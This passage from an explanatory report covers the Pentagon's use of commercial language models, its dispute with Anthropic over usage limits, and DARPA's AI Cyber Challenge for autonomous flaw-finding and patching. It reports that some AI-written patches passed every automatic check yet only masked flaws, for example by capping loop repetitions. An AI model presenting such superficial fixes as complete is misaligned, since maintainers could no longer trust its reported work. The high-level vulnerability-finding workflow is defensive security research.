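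### Three million potential users

The military's own use of commercial models is the most obvious challenge to Tompkins's argument. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described that use in *Science and Technology Posture*, a written statement to a House subcommittee in May 2026. The Pentagon had given its three million personnel access to GenAI.mil, a platform that runs leading companies' language models on a secure but unclassified network. In five months, 1.4 million people had used it and entered more than 65 million prompts. That averages about 46 prompts per user, or roughly nine a month, so many people probably used it only occasionally.

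Michael said they drafted reports and letters, wrote and debugged software, and worked on operational problems. His main example was the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which used the platform to write a complete operations order for an exercise. Such an order can exceed 2,000 pages and has historically taken six to nine months to write, but nine writers finished this one in six weeks.

The companies do build for the military when it is a large enough customer. Two weeks before Michael's statement, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight American companies to put AI on its secret and top secret networks. The agreements also weaken the point about secrecy, at least for companies large enough to get one.

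Most of the uses Michael listed, however, are the office work that Turek had already said language models could do. The number of users shows that people find a tool convenient, and the six weeks show that it saves time, but neither shows how often the models were wrong or whether the users noticed. The operations order is a harder case for Turek's distinction. It is a document, but in a war it would tell units where to go and what to attack, so a mistake that an officer missed could kill people even though no model had made a "life or death decision."

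### When the supplier says no

Relying on vendors also carries the risk that they will restrict how the military uses their models, which the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made public in early 2026. Anthropic did not allow the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

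Anthropic's objection was partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, much as Turek had said in 2024 that industry was not ready for many life-or-death uses. But the dispute was also about who sets the rules. A model might be good enough for a military task but unavailable because the company objects or the government has cut the company off. Tompkins's remark about differing needs could cover this problem, but she did not raise it with KPMG.

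This is only a modest argument for more DARPA research. The agency can't afford to build a replacement for a leading commercial model, and agreements with eight companies are a cheaper protection against losing one of them. Those agreements would not help if the same trick could fool all eight companies' models. No single vendor has much reason to pay for research into weaknesses that competitors share, and that research costs far less than training a model.

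## The AI Cyber Challenge

Open-source software is another weakness that rival companies share. Anyone may use and modify it for free, and volunteers write and maintain much of it. DARPA (2023) cited a Linux Foundation estimate that open-source code is part of roughly 80 percent of the software behind phones, cars, power grids and factories. On 9 August 2023, the agency launched the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that use AI to find and fix security flaws in open-source programs.

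There are more software flaws than people to fix them. Synopsys, a software company, found at least one known vulnerability in 84 percent of more than 1,000 commercial codebases, according to Government Executive's *DARPA edges closer to using AI to expose cyber vulnerabilities* (2024). Many companies were therefore behind on fixing reported flaws before anyone looked for new ones.

Fisher said on a podcast in December 2023 that the challenge was motivated by a warning from Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence. Haines had told Congress that if China invaded Taiwan, it would very likely launch destructive cyberattacks on American civilian infrastructure. According to The Cipher Brief, Fisher hypothesized that AI could find and fix "a lot of the low-hanging fruit really quickly". There was some early evidence for this. In remarks that DARPA published, an I2O speaker described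 a study in which ChatGPT found faults and suggested repairs about as well as tools built for the job. It most often responded by asking for more information, and it did better still once it had some.

### Who started it, and why as a contest

Perri Adams, a program manager in I2O, created the contest, according to DARPA's *Perri Adams*. By August 2024 she had become a special assistant to the director, and Andrew Carney was running it. Under DARPA's usual rules, Fisher and Tompkins both had to agree to the program, but the agency does not appear to have published an account of either decision. At the launch, Arati Prabhakar, a former DARPA director who then headed the White House science office, briefed reporters on the companies' part in the contest (Roll Call's *Defense agency holds contest for AI tools to boost cybersecurity* (2023)). Adams, Fisher and Carney did most of the explaining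 of the contest, though Tompkins spoke to Fortune (2024) about the vulnerability of hospitals, utilities and financial systems when it reached its semifinal a year after the launch.

DARPA awards an ordinary contract based on a team's proposal, but a prize goes to whoever builds something that works, including people the agency would not have thought to fund. Anyone could register for the AI Cyber Challenge, and DARPA also paid up to seven small businesses to take part. Fisher said such contests were meant to galvanize a whole research community. No vehicle finished the course in DARPA's first driverless race in 2004, but five did a year later.

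Another reason for DARPA was the pace of AI. The I2O speaker pointed out that contestants could use the commercial labs' improved models at once. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits for the final, or $50,000 per finalist, along with technical support. Microsoft provided cloud computing credits for the semifinal and expert advice. The Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, advised on the challenges. The prize money grew from $18.5 million at the launch to $29.5 million after ARPA-H, the government's health research agency, joined in March 2024.

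### Following one flaw

DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper on its system, explains that contestants in the earlier contest worked on simplified programs in a specially built environment. The new contest used real C and Java programs, to which the organizers had added new flaws. The rules prohibited human help during the scored rounds, so each team had to build a fully autonomous cyber reasoning system.

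Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied all seven finalists' systems. The researchers include members of three finalist teams, including the winning team, and staff of the company that organized the contest. One of their cases is a flaw in Commons Compress, a Java library for packing and unpacking archives such as ZIP files. An archive may contain symbolic links, which are entries that point to another location. Unpacking should keep everything inside the folder the user chose, but the flaw allowed a disguised link to lead outside it, so a malicious archive could reach other files on the computer.

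A cyber reasoning system would deal with it in four steps:

1. It searches the code. The organizers presented this flaw as part of a recent change to the library, so a system could begin with the changed lines and look for a missing check.
2. It triggers the flaw to prove that it is real. Here it needs to build a test archive whose link escapes the folder. If the library blocks the link, the suspicion was wrong or the test was badly made.
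3. It writes a patch. A good one checks where each link leads and refuses those that lead outside, leaving the rest alone.
4. It checks the patch by rebuilding the library, trying the test archive again and running the project's own tests. If anything fails, it goes back to step 3 with the error report.

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues gave the same flaws to two AI agents that write patches. One patch for this flaw blocked the escape and passed every automatic check, but it also rewrote relative links ("the folder next to this one") as fixed locations. Links could then break if a user unpacked an archive and moved the folder, a case the project's tests did not cover.

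### What the language models added

The finalists used LLMs alongside much older program analysis methods. The most important is fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs, keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code, and alters those again.

| Step | Older program analysis | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Scanners that look for known bad patterns | Five teams used them to pick out likely flaws |
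| Trigger | All seven teams ran fuzzers | Five teams had them write triggering inputs; six used them to write starting inputs for the fuzzers |
| Patch | Crash reports, code indexes and debuggers supplied clues | All seven teams had them write the patches |
| Check | All seven teams rebuilt the program and retried the trigger; six ran the project's tests | Three teams also asked them to judge the patch |

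Fisher said in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode, that many contestants had expected the traditional tools to win. To see how well those tools would have done, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the final's 63 planted flaws, in three runs of up to six hours per test program. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow complicated formats. Six of the seven finalists each found 7 to 16 flaws that the fuzzer missed.

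The researchers credit most of that to LLMs, since few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. The inference is reasonable, but nobody measured the LLMs' contribution directly by running the finalists' systems without them.

### The semifinal and the final

DARPA held the semifinal in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The five programs included the Linux kernel and SQLite3, a widely used database. DARPA (2024) announced that seven teams had each won $2 million and a place in the final. The final's results came out on 8 August 2025, more than six months after Tompkins had left. Stephen Winchell spoke for the agency as its director.

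| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Nearly 40 | 7 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

These figures come from DARPA and combine all the teams' results, so no single system found 86 percent of the flaws. The 68 percent is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) calls it a share of those "identified". The teams patched 80 percent of the flaws they found.

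Some of the improvement came from easier conditions. In the semifinal a system had four hours and $100 for each challenge, according to AFCEA. In the final a team could spend up to $135,000 on 53 challenges, or about $2,500 each. The organizers also dropped the rule that a team had to prove a flaw itself before its patch could count.

The finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours and analyzed 54 million lines of code. A patch earned three to six points, a proof one or two, and a verdict on someone else's bug report at most one. Correctly linking a proof, a patch and a report could earn up to seven more, and a wrong link could lose as many. Late submissions earned as little as half the points. Inaccurate submissions also reduced a team's total on each challenge, by 6 percent if half its submissions were right and by 13 percent if only 40 percent were. Those penalties fit a multiplier of 1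 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of correct submissions, so the penalty was slight for a few wrong submissions but grew steeply as their share rose.

Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million with 393 points. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, won $3 million with 219, and Theori, a team from the United States and South Korea, won $1.5 million with 211. Theori would have come second without its accuracy penalty.

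Reliability contributed a lot to the gap at the top. One challenge, the network analysis program Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space, and Zhang and colleagues think it probably crippled both Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory and stopped. The researchers concluded that a system using standard techniques could have finished in the top three if it had kept working.

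DARPA reported an average cost of $152 per "competition task". DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives this as the cost of any success, including a proof of a flaw or a verdict on a report as well as a repair, and puts the seven teams' total spending at $359,000. If DARPA calculated the average by dividing total spending by the number of successes, it counted about 2,360 successes, far more than seven teams could have achieved without repeatedly proving the same flaws. Dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws that were patched gives about $8,300 each, but this overstates a typical team's cost per repaired flaw because the teams duplicated one another's work. That cost was probably between $152 and $8,300.

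### Answers a computer can check

The contest avoided much of the problem of deciding when to trust an AI system's judgment. Nobody had to trust the LLM that built the test archive, because the test showed whether the link escaped the folder, and a bad guess wasted only some computing time.

One part of the contest required the systems to judge whether bug reports were genuine. The organizers sent out 13 reports, 8 genuine and 5 false. Two teams that relied mainly on an LLM to judge the reports got 10 and 9 right, compared with the 8 they would have got by calling every report genuine. Two other teams answered only when they had evidence to support a report, chiefly a working proof. They made no mistakes, though this method could not identify false reports. Team Atlanta also relied on proofs, but its system matched them to two false reports.

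Patches are harder to check than proofs. Retrying the trigger shows that one attack no longer works, and the project's tests show that the functions they cover still work, but something else may have broken or a slightly different attack may still succeed. Zhang and colleagues used two agents to write patches and had experts read the ones that passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 20 of 53 by Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and 26 of 57 by a simpler agent built by Team Atlanta. Some of the rejected patches stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions, without fixing the mistake that caused it. One fixed a memory error but introduced a memory leak.

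The finalists whose systems tried several triggers against each patch, fuzzed the repaired program again or had an LLM review the work produced more accurate patches. About 84 percent of Team Atlanta's patches and 79 percent of Trail of Bits' were correct, so a maintainer who accepted every patch from these top two teams would still have installed a bad one roughly every five or six times. Checking every patch takes a lot of expert time, however. Claude Code's patches cost $120 in model use, and an expert needed a week to check them.

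### Planted flaws and real ones

Because the organizers planted the flaws themselves, they knew exactly which ones the systems had missed, and because the flaws were new, an LLM could not have memorized the answers. But the planted flaws were somewhat tidier than real ones. The organizers modeled most of them on past vulnerabilities, and a few were backdoors that were labeled with the word "flag" and that a system could fix just by deleting them. A single standard technique could find about half of the flaws.

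The choice of programs also helped. Every scored program had a harness, a small piece of code that automatically feeds the program test inputs, and the organizers excluded five programs from scoring because they had none. A system working on other software might have to write the harness first. Turek has warned that AI benchmarks often fail to predict real-world performance (FedScoop's *DARPA’s Matthew Turek on tackling cyber threats with AI language models*), and the competition could have had the same weakness.

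Every finalist found at least one real flaw, which is the best evidence that the systems could do more than find planted ones. In August 2025, DARPA counted 18 real flaws and 11 patches, and all of the patches were for Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed, so no success rate can be calculated to compare with the 86 percent for planted flaws.

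### After the contest

The finalists had to release their systems as open-source software to collect their prizes. All seven did so by September 2025, and Trail of Bits added a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a laptop. DARPA and ARPA-H then offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They had collected $830,000 of the money.

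Critical infrastructure operators, whom the contest was supposed to protect, have been slower to respond. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, said the company had agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Others did not see how the systems would work on their equipment, thought their own security staff were enough, or could not get permission. Trail of Bits had more success with the Department of Health and Human Services, searching for flaws in medical devices, but it had to build a new system because device software usually comes without readable source code. Operators may still benefit indirectly, since their suppliers use many of the open-source packages that the teams have repaired.

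### Compared with general-purpose models

General-purpose models had meanwhile become very good at the same work. In 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find serious software vulnerabilities, and said the model was too dangerous to release publicly. Nighswander was not surprised, saying "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now."

The finalists argued that their systems were much cheaper. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits said a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 running Claude on a large codebase and get little useful information. Finalists spent an average of about $51,000 each on the entire final, including computing, which makes the claim plausible. But Brunson was comparing a competitor's product with his own company's, and he cited no test of both on the same code. Prices and models have also changed since.

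Zhang and colleagues did compare patching directly, though with a much older model. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, correctly patched 33 of the 63 planted flaws. The researchers gave it a working trigger for each flaw, while the finalists had to find their own. Even so, the finalists repaired 16 flaws that neither of the researchers' agents could fix. General-purpose models were far stronger by late 2026, so that lead is weak evidence of how the 2025 systems would compare with them now.

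The two approaches also overlap. About 94 percent of the finalists' spending on LLMs went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and a team can replace an old model with a new one. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to make simpler systems possible, but they would keep the fuzzers and other tools because LLMs still hallucinate. Trail of Bits, which came second, avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed cheaper ones would be good enough if it divided the work well.
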